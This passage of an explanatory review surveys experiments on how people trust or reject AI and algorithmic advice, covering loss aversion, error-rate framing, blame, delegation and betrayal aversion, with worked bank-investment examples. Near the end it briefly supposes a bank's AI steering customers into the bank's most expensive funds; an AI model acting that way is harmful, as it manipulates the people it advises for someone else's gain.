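human: 0.80 × 80 − 0.20 × 20 = 60

The AI's recommendation is better by $5 on average. With loss aversion, and with α set to 1 for simplicity, the values become:

AI: 95 − 30λ

human: 64 − 4λ

These are equal when 31 = 26λ, so λ is about 1.19. Anyone with a higher λ prefers the human's recommendation. At the traditional estimate of 2.25, the human's recommendation is worth 55, twice the AI's 27.5.

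The dispute about the size of loss aversion therefore matters much more here than it did for the 70% AI and the 60% human, where no value of λ favoured the human. The average of 1.955 from Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis favours the human, and so does the 1.31 from Walasek and colleagues. The 1.16 that Zeif and Yechiam found for losses averaging $40 narrowly favours the AI.

Overweighting small probabilities pushes people further towards the human. With the 1992 weights, a 5% chance of a loss counts as about 11%, so the possible loss of $600 gets more than twice the weight it should. A 95% chance of a gain counts as only 79%. For somebody who isn't loss averse (a λ of 1), the value of the AI's recommendation falls from 65 to about 12, while the human's falls from 60 to about 43, so even that person strongly prefers the human.

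The curvature of the value function has the opposite effect, since an α of 0.88 reduces the impact of losing $600. The table shows the λ above which a person prefers the human under each combination of assumptions.

| | Probabilities as stated | Probabilities with the 1992 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally (α = 1) | 1.19 | 0.50 |
| Additional dollars count less (α = 0.88) | 1.51 | 0.62 |

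Probability weighting affects the choice more than the curve does. Even many loss-tolerant people would choose the human when the weights are included. If they are left out, the choice depends on exactly how loss averse a person is, and people with a λ between 1.19 and 1.51 could choose either the human or the AI.

Multiplying all the amounts by ten wouldn't change these figures, but the bank customer would then lose the whole $6,000 they were thinking of investing if the AI's bad outcome occurred. If that money was next year's rent, the customer would have good reason to turn the AI down even with a λ of 1 and an accurate sense of the odds.

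Success rates would not show any of this. Someone who knew only that the AI made money 95% of the time and the human 80% of the time would probably describe a preference for the human as algorithm aversion.

None of the experiments above tests a choice that carries a small chance of a large loss. The students in Wolfsburg could miss out on €4 or €1 but couldn't lose anything, and the algorithm failed often, 30% of the time. Holbrook and colleagues' participants imagined terrible outcomes, but their own rewards were fixed. A general preference for humans in grave decisions wouldn't show that the risk of a rare, large loss deters people from relying on an AI more than it deters them from relying on a human.

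Researchers could find out for an average of less than €7 per participant. They could scale the amounts down to a gain of €1 and a loss of €6, and pay participants €6 for an earlier task so that they had something to lose. Half of the participants would see the AI recommend the option with the rare large loss, and the other half would see a human recommend it. If people avoided that option more when the AI recommended it, they would be reacting to the adviser as well as to the risk.

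The answer would affect how companies should describe their systems. Filiz and colleagues suggest that advertisers of medical or investment algorithms should use neutral words and not draw unnecessary attention to general risks. This might help customers accept an algorithm that fails less often than a human and no more severely. But for the AI in this example, the 5% chance of losing $600 is the main thing a customer needs to know.

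## How AI errors are described and experienced

A company whose AI is wrong 10% of the time can truthfully advertise either that error rate or the 90% success rate. Psychologists call this choice attribute framing, because it presents one feature of something in a good or bad light. It differs from gain or loss framing, which describes what a person could win or lose, but the two can occur together. For example, when the students in Wolfsburg could lose €3, their instructions also gave each adviser's chance of failure instead of its chance of success.

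### Error rates and success rates

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested attribute framing with 175 university students (average age 18.5). The students imagined they were doctors and classified tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether dark or light cells were more common. They classified 60 samples with the help of a simulated AI and then 25 without it. The researchers describe no bonus for accuracy.

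The AI was right about every sample except those with 40% dark cells, which it always got wrong. These made up ten of the 60 samples, so its error rate was 16.7%. Before starting, 64 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read nothing about its accuracy. The table shows how often the students misclassified samples with 40% dark cells.

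| What the students read | Errors with the AI's advice | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors protects people better than emphasising accuracy. The averages fit this, but the 7-point gap between the two descriptions could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval about −5 to 19 points). The groups differed detectably only in the second half of the samples with advice, and only between students who read "20% are wrong" and those who read nothing. After the AI was turned off, the groups didn't differ detectably, so the experiment is weak evidence that either description stops people from adopting an AI's bias.

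Earlier research is also divided. According to Vicente and Matute, Kim and Song found that people were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations if they knew its accuracy, but it made no difference whether they read "80% accuracy" or "20% error rate". Lacson and colleagues did find a difference between the two descriptions when people had to spot a letter among other letters. There is therefore better evidence for giving people a figure than for choosing one figure over the other.

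Surprisingly, students who had read that 80% of the recommendations were correct estimated that 35% had been wrong, compared with 27% for those who had read "20% are wrong" and 22% for those who had read nothing. The last group's estimate was the most accurate, but they copied the most errors. The AI was always wrong about one kind of sample and always right about the rest, so to calibrate their trust, students needed to know which samples to check as well as the overall error rate.

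### Autonomy and learning

Companies also describe how an AI works. In *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*, Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025) ran an online experiment with 592 people about an AI-based system for dynamic electricity tariffs, in which prices change over time. They described the AI's autonomy and ability to learn in either positive or negative terms, while keeping the facts the same.

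A positive description of the AI's learning ability increased trust, but a positive description of its autonomy did not. The autonomy description also reduced reliance, which a company that measured only trust would have missed.

Praise for an AI's autonomy may remind people that it will act without asking them. A customer who reads that an AI "takes care of everything" might wonder who decides when the washing machine runs. This is a guess, but it fits Park and colleagues' finding that people rejected chatbot advisers far more often when the adviser would act on their behalf.

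Strunk and colleagues also report that trust fully explained the link between the description of learning and reliance, but not the link between the description of autonomy and reliance. The evidence for the role of trust is weaker than the evidence for the effects of the descriptions themselves, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random but couldn't assign trust. Something else that changed along with trust may have affected reliance.

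### Warnings and news about AI in general

Most people hear about AI in general long before they read about a particular system. In two more experiments, Vicente and Matute tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make wrong recommendations. They recruited participants online, paying 198 people £1.29 each for the first experiment and 243 people £1.30 each for the second. The task was the same as before, except that the AI now got samples with 60% dark cells wrong.

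In the first of these experiments, people who had read the warning misclassified 17% of those samples when they had the AI's advice, while people who hadn't read it misclassified about 30%. In the second, the figures were 32% and 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who never received advice misclassified only 4%, so the AI's advice led to many more errors even when people had been warned.

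The warning may have helped more after the AI was turned off. In the second experiment, people who had read the warning made errors on 15% of these samples, compared with 24% for those who hadn't read it and 6% for those who had never had advice. Vicente and Matute emphasise that the warned group no longer differed detectably from people who had worked alone. But it didn't differ detectably from the unwarned group either. The gap between the warned and unwarned groups was larger in the first experiment and in the same direction, so the warning probably helps, though it is unclear by how much.

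The researchers also varied whether the AI missed the disease or raised a false alarm. A missed disease could be more serious for a patient, so they expected people to resist that kind of advice more. They found no reliable difference, perhaps because the answers didn't affect participants' pay or any real patient.

A warning can also make people reject good advice. This task was too easy to reveal that effect, because people could see the right answer and rarely made mistakes when the AI was right. Vicente and Matute mention research by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

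Like this general warning, news stories usually concern AI as a whole, not the system a reader is about to use. Stories about AI's benefits probably make attitudes warmer and those about its dangers cooler, but frightening news may not always make people judge AI more harshly. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) cites research on media framing that suggests people sometimes excuse an AI's failure to detect a danger when the outcome is catastrophic.

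Whether a news story changes how people act on a particular recommendation appears to be an open question, and showing that it changes their attitudes wouldn't settle it. In Vicente and Matute's three experiments, people who trusted healthcare AI more also copied more of its errors, but trust accounted for only 12% to 18% of the variation in copying. Participants also rated their trust after the task, so following the AI may have raised their trust rather than the reverse. A direct test would show people a positive or negative story, give them right and wrong advice on an unrelated task, and count how often they follow each.

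### After seeing an algorithm make mistakes

People also learn about an AI's errors by watching it work. The claim that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err comes from the 2015 article by Dietvorst and colleagues, which compares two drivers. One leaves the usual route on a hunch, arrives 20 minutes late and thinks little of it. The other makes the same mistake by following a GPS and becomes reluctant to use it again.

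Dietvorst and colleagues tested this idea by varying what people saw before they chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In one experiment, 361 people forecast the success of business students. One group saw how the model had done on 15 students, another made 15 forecasts and saw their own results, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. In a repeat of the experiment, 354 other people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's.

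The researchers also ran two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people. Participants received $1 and could earn up to $1 more. They ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. The model had a much larger advantage here, as people's errors were almost twice as big as the model's.

In all four experiments, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Seeing a human's errors didn't make people significantly less likely to choose the human. Most people who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model outperform the human. The drop was still clear in three of the four experiments when the researchers compared only these people with those who hadn't seen the model's forecasts.

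Confidence followed the same pattern. Among the 361 participants, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 out of 5 for those who hadn't seen its forecasts and 2.6 for those who had. Their confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.5 and 2.7, regardless of what they had seen.

But losing confidence in the model was partly sensible, because its forecasts were accurate enough to earn the $1 bonus only about 18% of the time. People who had seen no forecasts expected 47%, while those who had seen only the model's forecasts gave a more realistic estimate of 28%.

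People made their mistake when comparing the model with themselves. Their own forecasts earned the bonus only about 14% of the time, but those who had seen only the model's forecasts thought they would succeed more often than the model (33% against 28%). Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own still expected the model to do slightly better (37% against 32%). Dietvorst and colleagues collected these estimates after the choice, so some people may have been justifying the choice they had already made.

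Loss aversion could explain the pattern if people treat what they expect from a forecaster as a reference point. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 17. The real figures were about 6 and 2. The model therefore fell further below expectations, and its errors could have felt like a bigger loss. However, participants in the 410-person experiment who had watched the model rated its performance against their expectations near the middle of the scale on average, so they don't seem to have been very disappointed.

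People may instead have thought the model couldn't improve. They rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model as better at weighing information consistently. A statistical formula from 2015 did stay the same from one forecast to the next. People might forgive an AI more readily if they believe it learns, which would fit the increase in trust that Strunk and colleagues found.

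### The appeal of a near-perfect answer

People can also prefer a human to an algorithm they know is better on average. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, explain this by diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. They tested the idea in nine studies with 4,820 participants.

Suppose the bank customer wants a forecast of a fund's annual return. The AI's forecast is always 4 percentage points off. A banker's forecast is exactly right half of the time and 10 points off the other half. Their average errors are:

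AI: 4

banker: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

The AI is better on average. But suppose the customer's displeasure grows with the square root of the error, so that an error four times as large feels only twice as bad. The average displeasure is then:

AI: √4 = 2

banker: 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √10 = 1.58

The customer prefers the banker, who at least has a chance of being exactly right.

This curve has the same shape as prospect theory's value function for losses. Loss aversion doesn't affect the choice, because every error counts as a loss and λ cancels out. But the curve has to bend quite sharply, with an exponent below about 0.76, for the customer to choose the banker. With an exponent of 0.88, as in the 1992 estimates, the customer's displeasure would be 3.39 with the AI and 3.79 with the banker, so the customer would choose the AI.

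Diminishing sensitivity also makes an algorithm's advantage seem smaller when the future is hard to predict. In this example, cutting an error from 2 to 0 reduces displeasure by 1.41, while cutting it from 12 to 10 reduces displeasure by only 0.30. Investment returns are very hard to predict, so a customer might care little that an AI's forecasts are somewhat better than a banker's.

Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes how Dietvorst and Bharti tested this prediction. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. As the task became more uncertain, they chose their own forecasts more often, even if they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. Their belief that their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect mattered more. In another experiment, participants paid more to upgrade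 to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings.

A later experiment shows the preference for occasional perfection more directly. In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) had 501 online workers predict the output of an imaginary machine that turned three numbers into one. After 20 practice rounds, they chose whether their own prediction or a statistical model's would determine a bonus of up to $1, which shrank by 10 cents for each unit of error. The model was always off by 1 for half the workers, while for the rest it was exactly right half the time and off by 2 otherwise.

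Both models had an average error of 1 and average earnings of 90 cents. But 36% of workers chose the model that was always slightly wrong, while 51% chose the one that was sometimes perfect. The 95% confidence interval for this 15-point gap is about 7 to 24 points. In both groups, many workers gave up money by relying on their own predictions, which were off by an average of 1.77 in practice.

People don't always prefer a model that is sometimes perfect. In another of Dietvorst's experiments, 504 workers chose between a model that was always off by 1 and one that was perfect on two of ten predictions but off by 4 or 8 on the rest. The expected bonus was the same, and 92% chose the model that was always off by 1. Diminishing sensitivity might lead people to worry too little about the occasional disastrous errors of an AI that usually does well, but they are unlikely to ignore errors that are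 both large and common. A large error in these experiments also cost only part of a small bonus, so the results may not apply to someone who could lose $6,000.

The 2020 explanation fits the 2015 results poorly. In the 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people in every group thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. If people wanted perfection most, they should have chosen the model. Yet even among participants in the largest experiment who thought the model was more likely to be perfect than they were, only 63% chose it if they hadn't seen it perform, and 55% if they had. Diminishing sensitivity may therefore explain why people prefer their own judgement in uncertain tasks, but it doesn't fully explain why seeing an algorithm's errors puts them off.

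Dietvorst has also suggested that people judge an algorithm by whether it will meet a target rather than whether it will beat human judgement. Chicago Booth describes a study in which participants learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their goal and stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. A model that earned the bonus only 18% of the time would look like a failure by that standard. But targets can't be the whole explanation, because participants in 2015 were least likely to choose the model when the target was easiest.

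### Severe errors and late errors

Some errors damage trust more than others. In September 2024, Freel and colleagues showed 364 online participants a simulated AI that classified 14 images. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social media moderators looking for content that could harm children. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, on the first image, the last image or one in between. The mistake was either severe or mild, based on 117 other people's ratings of the images. Participants earned $12 an hour regardless of their answers.

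Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5, averaging 3.03 in the severe groups and 3.27 in the mild ones. Trust was lowest among people who saw a severe error on the last image, averaging 2.72, compared with 3.35 when the last error was mild. One participant said of the AI, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

It is reasonable to care how severe an error is, since a false alarm that could get somebody killed matters more than a harmless one. The effect of timing is harder to justify, because one error in 14 is much the same evidence wherever it occurs, unless a late error suggests that the AI is getting worse. People may have given the last image too much weight because it was fresh in their minds. An error on the last image also leaves no later images on which the AI could regain trust. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

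Freel and colleagues argue that late, severe errors are especially damaging when the stakes are high, because they found significant differences between groups only in the military setting. In that setting, people who saw a severe error at the end rated their trust 0.85 points lower than people who saw no error. In the social media setting, the gap was 0.55 points, which wasn't significant. But each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, and the two gaps aren't clearly different from each other. The experiment is stronger evidence that severity and timing matter than that they matter more in the military setting.

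Other researchers have found that early failures do more damage. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start became less likely to follow its advice, so they kept errors out of the first ten samples in their own experiments. An early failure can influence every later decision, but Freel and colleagues measured trust only once, at the end. They also didn't measure reliance, since participants never had to decide whether to act on the AI's next classification.

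### Insulin doses and repeated decisions

The best test of whether people abandon algorithms after errors would involve people who use one repeatedly and are harmed when it fails. Wilson Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* reports such evidence from 221,000 decisions about insulin doses. Patients could follow an algorithm's recommendation or their own judgement, and a wrong dose can be dangerous.

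Lin found that patients reduced their use of the algorithm after it made a mistake, but by less than they increased their use of it after making a mistake themselves. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people were harsher on algorithms than on themselves.

This difference can add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient's chance of using the algorithm falls by 2 percentage points after each of its errors and rises by 3 points after each of the patient's own. After ten errors of each kind, the patient would be 10 points more likely to use the algorithm, even though each of its errors made them less likely to use it.

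A laboratory experiment by Lin suggests why the results differ. Feedback favoured humans when people made a single decision, as in the 2015 experiments, and favoured algorithms when people decided repeatedly. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to choose one forecaster for everything that counted towards their bonus. The patients could ignore the algorithm for one dose and return to it for the next, so doubting it once didn't have to mean rejecting it permanently. Repeated use also gives people more chances to notice their own errors, which are easy to forget when they see only the algorithm's latest failure.

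The field data have weaknesses that the laboratory experiments don't. Patients who used the algorithm regularly may have liked it more than most people would, and those who hated it may have stopped using it. It is also hard to know what caused a bad result. If a patient's blood sugar rises after an unexpectedly large meal, the recommended dose may have been reasonable given the data the algorithm had. Patients who easily forgive an algorithm's mistakes aren't necessarily using it well, since some of those mistakes may be good reasons to stop using it.

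Still, the insulin study seriously challenges the idea that people generally punish algorithms more than themselves. It involves far more decisions than the 2015 experiments, and the patients had their own health at stake instead of a few dollars. The bank customer's one-time choice about $6,000 is more like the 2015 experiments. A customer who asked the same AI about a small investment every month would be more like the patients, and might keep using it after a loss that would put off someone deciding only once.

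## Blame, betrayal and going against a recommendation

In the insulin study, a bad dose could come from the patient's own judgement or from the algorithm, and patients reacted differently to the two. Similarly, a $2,000 loss could feel worse to a bank customer who ignored the AI's warning than to one who followed its advice, and worse still to one whose banker secretly earned a commission on the fund. Loss aversion alone doesn't explain these differences, because it depends on the size of a loss and the reference point, not on who caused it.

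### When the recommendation becomes the reference point

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a person who minds an error more after going against an algorithm's advice. They suggest two reasons. First, a judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation may face an audit or a public outcry if the defendant commits a crime. Second, people may treat the recommended action as their reference point, so that a worse outcome than that action would have produced feels like a loss.

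Suppose the bank customer can invest or keep the money in savings. Investing costs $2,000 if the fund falls, and staying in savings means missing a $1,000 gain if it rises. Let p be the chance that the fund will fall, as the customer judges it after taking the AI's advice into account. Investing is the better choice when:

2,000p < 1,000(1 − p)

This is true when p is below 33%. Now suppose that errors hurt twice as much if the customer has gone against the AI. If the AI recommended savings, the customer invests only when:

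4,000p < 1,000(1 − p)

This requires p to be below 20%. If the AI recommended investing, missing the gain is the error that hurts twice as much, so the customer invests when:

2,000p < 2,000(1 − p)

Now p only has to be below 50%, so a customer who puts the risk between 20% and 50% will do whatever the AI recommends. At 25%, the customer should invest but will stay in savings if the AI recommends it. At 40%, the customer should stay in savings but will invest on the AI's advice. This over-reliance comes from being unwilling to overrule the AI, not from trusting it too much, and it can happen even when the customer knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

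McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the harm with an example in which the person and the algorithm each get one of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The outcome is bad if the numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends the safe option when its number is above 0.5. The table applies the bank customer's costs to this example.

| How the customer decides | Average cost of errors |
|---|---|
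| Without the AI | $333 |
| With the AI's advice, minding all errors equally | $167 |
| With the AI's advice, minding errors against it twice as much | $184 |
| By always following the AI | $375 |

Doubling the pain of going against the AI costs only $17, so the advice is still well worth having. But as the pain grows, the customer gets closer to always following the AI and ignoring evidence the AI doesn't have, which is worse than having no AI. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers should make an algorithm less likely to give the advice people are afraid to overrule, and have it make no recommendation when it is unsure.

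McLaughlin and Spiess didn't test this theory with an experiment. They do cite Albright, who studied bail decisions and found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. The model predicts such a change, though it could have other causes.

The model also shows a gap in the usual predictions about loss aversion, because researchers can't tell whether it will make a customer more or less cautious unless they know the customer's reference point. Suppose the customer has a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2. If the reference point is the recommended option, errors made by going against the AI hurt exactly twice as much. If it is the money in savings, as the earlier examples assumed, the customer would invest only if p were below 20%, whatever the AI recommended. When the AI recommends investing, the customer would therefore be much less cautious than somebody who isn't loss averse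 in the first case, and much more cautious in the second.

### Advice to invest and advice not to invest

If people take their savings as the reference point, loss aversion should make them more willing to accept advice against investing than advice to invest. Basu, Dennis and colleagues found this pattern among experts who evaluated investments. Their paper, *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, reports two randomised experiments, a field study and interviews. The experts' evaluations moved towards an AI's advice when it advised against investing, but its advice to invest had no significant effect. The researchers argue that loss aversion didn't cause this difference.

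Basu and colleagues propose an explanation based on two kinds of knowledge. Explicit knowledge is facts that people can write down, such as a company's finances. Tacit knowledge is judgement that is hard to put into words, such as a sense of whether the founders have a good idea. The experts thought that an AI could find a good reason to reject an investment from explicit knowledge alone, but that it also needed tacit knowledge to recognise a good one. So when it advised them to invest, they assessed the tacit factors themselves and often came to a different conclusion.

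An earlier conference paper by the same researchers, *Human Decision Making in AI Augmented Systems* (2021), uses data from January 2017 to December 2018 on 2,783 initial coin offerings, in which start-ups raise money by selling crypto tokens. A rating website's bot scored each offering from observable features, such as details of the team and its marketing. Human experts then saw the bot's rating and gave their own, from 1 to 5. They tended to agree with the bot when its rating was low and to make up their own minds when it was high.

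In that paper, the researchers had predicted the result from loss aversion. Most of these offerings failed, so they expected experts to worry about losses and give extra weight to the bot's low ratings. They later rejected this explanation because they didn't find the same asymmetry when the advice came from humans. Loss aversion is about the money, so it should make a warning more persuasive than a recommendation to invest, no matter who gives the advice.

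The argument is sensible, but its strength depends on whether the experts paid any attention to human advice. According to a working paper from the same project, *Asymmetric Influence in AI-Augmented Systems* (2021), the experts who followed the bot's low ratings were not influenced by other human experts. People who completely ignore an adviser will ignore warnings and encouragement equally, however loss averse they are. The case against loss aversion would be much stronger if human advice had influenced the experts equally in both directions.

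The experts also had a good reason to check the bot's high ratings. Only about 18% of the tokens were still trading above zero a year later. If a bot correctly identified 70% of the successes and 70% of the failures, its warnings would be right 91% of the time, but its recommendations to invest would be right only 34% of the time. That is still nearly double the 18% success rate across all offerings, so experts who ignored the recommendations would lose useful information.

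Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues, in *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, studied advice that looks like a surprising loss. In their online rental market experiment, an owner who normally charges $100 a night, for example, might be advised to charge $60. Participants followed a recommendation less often when it was presented as an anomalous loss than when it was presented as a gain. The drop was smaller when the adviser was an AI, and the chance to ask for an explanation made little difference.

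Jenkin and colleagues based their prediction partly on loss aversion, which could explain why people rejected the apparent loss but can't easily explain why they minded it less from an AI. Perhaps people suspect a human who gives strange advice of carelessness or a hidden motive, but assume that an AI has spotted something in the data. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that gains and losses affected how people used a human's advice but not a computer's. Basu and colleagues, however, found an asymmetry between gains and losses only for the AI, so people don't simply react less to losses whenever a machine is involved.

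### Passing on the blame

People who make decisions for others may worry more about being blamed for the outcome than about the outcome itself, so they might hand unpleasant decisions to an algorithm. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, tested this with 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany between March and May 2018. Participants imagined that they were executives at a large company and predicted how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants. Half read that the company would promote the engineers with the best scores, and half that it would dismiss those with the worst. Accurate predictions improved participants' chances of winning a shopping voucher worth €25 to €75.

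Before starting, participants could choose to use an algorithm's predictions instead of their own. The researchers described it as a sophisticated algorithm created by experts, but it was only about as accurate as the participants. Its predictions were off by an average of 20.0 points on a 100-point scale, and theirs by 20.7. The choice therefore hardly affected anyone's chance of a prize, which made it a good way to look for motives other than accuracy.

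Only 23% of participants chose the algorithm. The share was 25% for dismissals and 21% for promotions, a gap that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval about −5 to 14 percentage points). Seeing the algorithm at work made a larger difference, as 15% of those who first watched it make ten predictions chose it, compared with 30% of those who hadn't seen it. Maasland and Weißmüller conclude that aversion to algorithms was stronger than the wish to avoid blame.

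But participants had very little blame to avoid, because the engineers were imaginary and no boss or colleague would ask them to defend their choices. The experiment shows that an unpleasant subject isn't enough to make people delegate to an algorithm. It provides little evidence about whether a manager who has to face the people being dismissed would delegate.

Hüholt and Szech examined something closer to real responsibility in a second study of charitable donations, with 4,843 adults in Germany and the United States. As in their first study, participants could choose between two donations or delegate the choice. This time, only half made decisions about real donations, while the other half knew the choice was hypothetical. The AI was a real neural network trained on other participants' choices.

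| | Hypothetical donation | Real donation |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated to the AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| Delegated to another participant | 20.7% | 15.9% |

People were slightly more willing to delegate to the AI, and less willing to delegate to a human, when the donation was real rather than hypothetical. Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its ability to make such decisions higher when the donation was real, at an average of 2.81 out of 5 compared with 2.63. Those who could delegate only to a human gave the AI an average of 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people convinced themselves the AI was capable so that they could hand over the decision with a clear conscience.

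If so, the wish to escape responsibility can make trust less calibrated, since nothing about the AI had changed. But the difference was small, and it may have had nothing to do with responsibility. People with a real decision to make may have thought harder about whether an AI could do it well than people who couldn't use the AI and had no reason to think about it.

Delegating to a machine may also reduce punishment by others. Irlenbusch describes a 2022 experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people could punish someone who had delegated a task that went badly. They were more lenient when the task had gone to a machine than when it had gone to another person. Someone who expects that leniency has a reason to choose an AI even if a human would do the job equally well.

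Blame can also make people avoid AI. Irlenbusch reports that Allen and Choudhury (2022) found more algorithm aversion among experienced workers, who felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. A beginner can say that faulty advice seemed right at the time, but colleagues may expect an expert to have noticed the mistake. Hüholt and Szech also cite research by Gogoll and Uhl (2018) in which observers gave smaller rewards to people who had delegated to a machine instead of a human. People who are punished less because they delegated to a machine may therefore also receive less credit.

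Which way blame pushes depends on whether people expect more of it for following the AI or for overruling it. Suppose an error costs a worker 10 points on a performance review. The worker is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 70% of the time. The expected costs are:

following the AI: 0.30 × 10 = 3

overruling it: 0.40 × 10 = 4

Suppose an employer deducts 10 points for each error, and the AI is wrong 30% of the time while the worker is wrong 40% of the time. The worker loses 3 points on average by following the AI and 4 by overruling it, so the worker should follow it. But if the employer deducts 4 extra points for errors that come from following the AI, the expected loss from following rises to 0.30 × 14, or 4.2 points, and the worker is better off rejecting the more accurate advice. Now suppose the AI is right only half the time, so the worker loses 5 points on average by following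 it. If the employer instead deducts 3 extra points for errors that come from overruling the AI, the expected loss from overruling rises to 0.40 × 13, or 5.2 points. The worker is then better off following the AI even though it makes more mistakes than the worker does.

Doctors are likely to rely too much on an AI if their hospital investigates them only when they overrule it, and too little if the hospital holds them fully responsible for its mistakes. They can do either without being loss averse or misjudging the AI.

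### When an adviser might betray you

Blame concerns what others will think of a decision, but people may also mind how an adviser has treated them. Betrayal aversion is a strong dislike of having someone violate the trust that a relationship implies. *A Jagged Little Pill* (Kormylo, 2023) illustrates it with research by Koehler and Gershoff (2003), in which participants chose between the air bags of two cars. With the first, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived.

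Given a choice between two air bags, only 32.6% of participants chose the one that cut the risk of death almost in half. Loss aversion can't explain this, because the loss is death with either air bag, so the loss-aversion coefficient λ cancels out. Participants seem to have thought it especially bad to be killed by the air bag itself, which was supposed to protect them.

In *Till Tech Do Us Part*, Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues (2025) asked whether people feel the same way about financial algorithms. Kormylo's dissertation describes two experiments. In the main one, 275 US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk joined a video call and played an investment game. In each of 40 rounds, they could decide for themselves how much to put into a risky asset or let an adviser decide. They received $5 plus their earnings from the game, which averaged about $9.

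An MBA student who appeared on the call advised some participants, and an algorithm represented by a graphic advised the rest. Both gave the same advice, because the student submitted the algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm was a statistical formula designed for this market rather than a chatbot, and the researchers truthfully told participants that it earned more on average than people who decided for themselves.

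After ten rounds, one group received a warning that the adviser might occasionally invest too much on purpose. Another group received a warning about accidental errors, and a third received no warning. The table shows how often participants used the adviser in the remaining 30 rounds.

| Warning | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Accidental errors | 45.2% | 48.9% |
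| Investing too much on purpose | 29.1% | 46.2% |

The warning about deliberate over-investment cut use of the human by 16 percentage points (p = 0.023) but didn't reduce use of the algorithm. The two effects differed by about 21 points (p = 0.031). Participants given this warning about the human also reported more concern about feeling betrayed, but those given it about the algorithm did not.

The second experiment involved 123 students at Virginia Tech, a different human adviser and a laboratory that forbids researchers to deceive participants. The threat of betrayal reduced use of the human adviser by 12 points, a borderline result (p = 0.091), and again didn't reduce use of the algorithm. The two effects differed by 20 points (p = 0.026). Only 48 students had the human adviser, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but seeing the same pattern in such a different group is encouraging.

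The financial cost of betrayal aversion is less clear. *Till Tech Do Us Part* estimates it at 20% of earnings. In the main experiment, participants warned about deliberate over-investment by the human earned $2.15 less than those given no warning (p = 0.072). But participants warned about accidental errors also earned $1.50 less, even though they used the human as often as those given no warning. Much of the $2.15 may therefore be luck. The evidence from the students is stronger, because the warning about deliberate over-investment lowered their earnings by $2.13 (p = 0.003).

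The two warnings differed in risk as well as intention. Investing too much exposes people to bigger losses, while an accidental error could mean investing too much or too little, so a cautious participant might have avoided the over-investing adviser without feeling betrayed. However, the same participant should also have avoided the over-investing algorithm. The comparison with the algorithm is therefore better evidence of betrayal aversion than the comparison between the two warnings.

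People may still feel betrayed by an AI in some cases. Participants had met the human adviser, if only on a video call, whereas the AI was a graphic on a screen with nothing obvious to gain by cheating them. A bank, however, has something to gain from its AI's advice. A customer who discovers that the AI has been steering people into the bank's most expensive funds may well feel betrayed, though perhaps by the bank rather than the AI. Kormylo also points out that the earlier research on objects was about products that protect people's physical safety, so people might react to an AI that gives medical advice more as they did to the air bags.

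### Mistaking these reactions for loss aversion

Fear of blame could make bank customers refuse an AI's advice to invest in exactly the same cases as loss aversion would, so a researcher who records only their choices cannot tell the two apart. Suppose an investment could gain $1,000 or lose $2,000, and a customer's family would criticise the loss but never notice a missed gain. If the criticism feels as bad as losing another $2,000, the customer will invest only when the chance of a loss is below 20%, just like somebody who has a λ of 2 and no family to answer to. To separate the two explanations, the researcher would have to keep some customers' decisions private and see whether that makes them more willing to invest.

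Doubts about an AI's tacit knowledge are just as easy to mistake for loss aversion, since they also lead people to accept warnings and reject advice to invest. Adding a human adviser whom people are known to listen to would help separate the two. If customers are equally reluctant to invest on that person's advice, loss aversion becomes a more likely explanation.

Betrayal aversion is a confound mainly when people choose between a human and an AI. If the threat of a loss makes them wonder whether the human will cheat or slack off, they may shift towards the AI. Loss aversion predicts the same shift when the AI has the better odds, so betrayal aversion could have contributed to Bockstedt and Buckman's result. An experiment could test for this by telling some participants that the human earns more when they do. People worried about blame may instead prefer a human who can share the responsibility,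 which is one possible reason for the opposite result in Wolfsburg.

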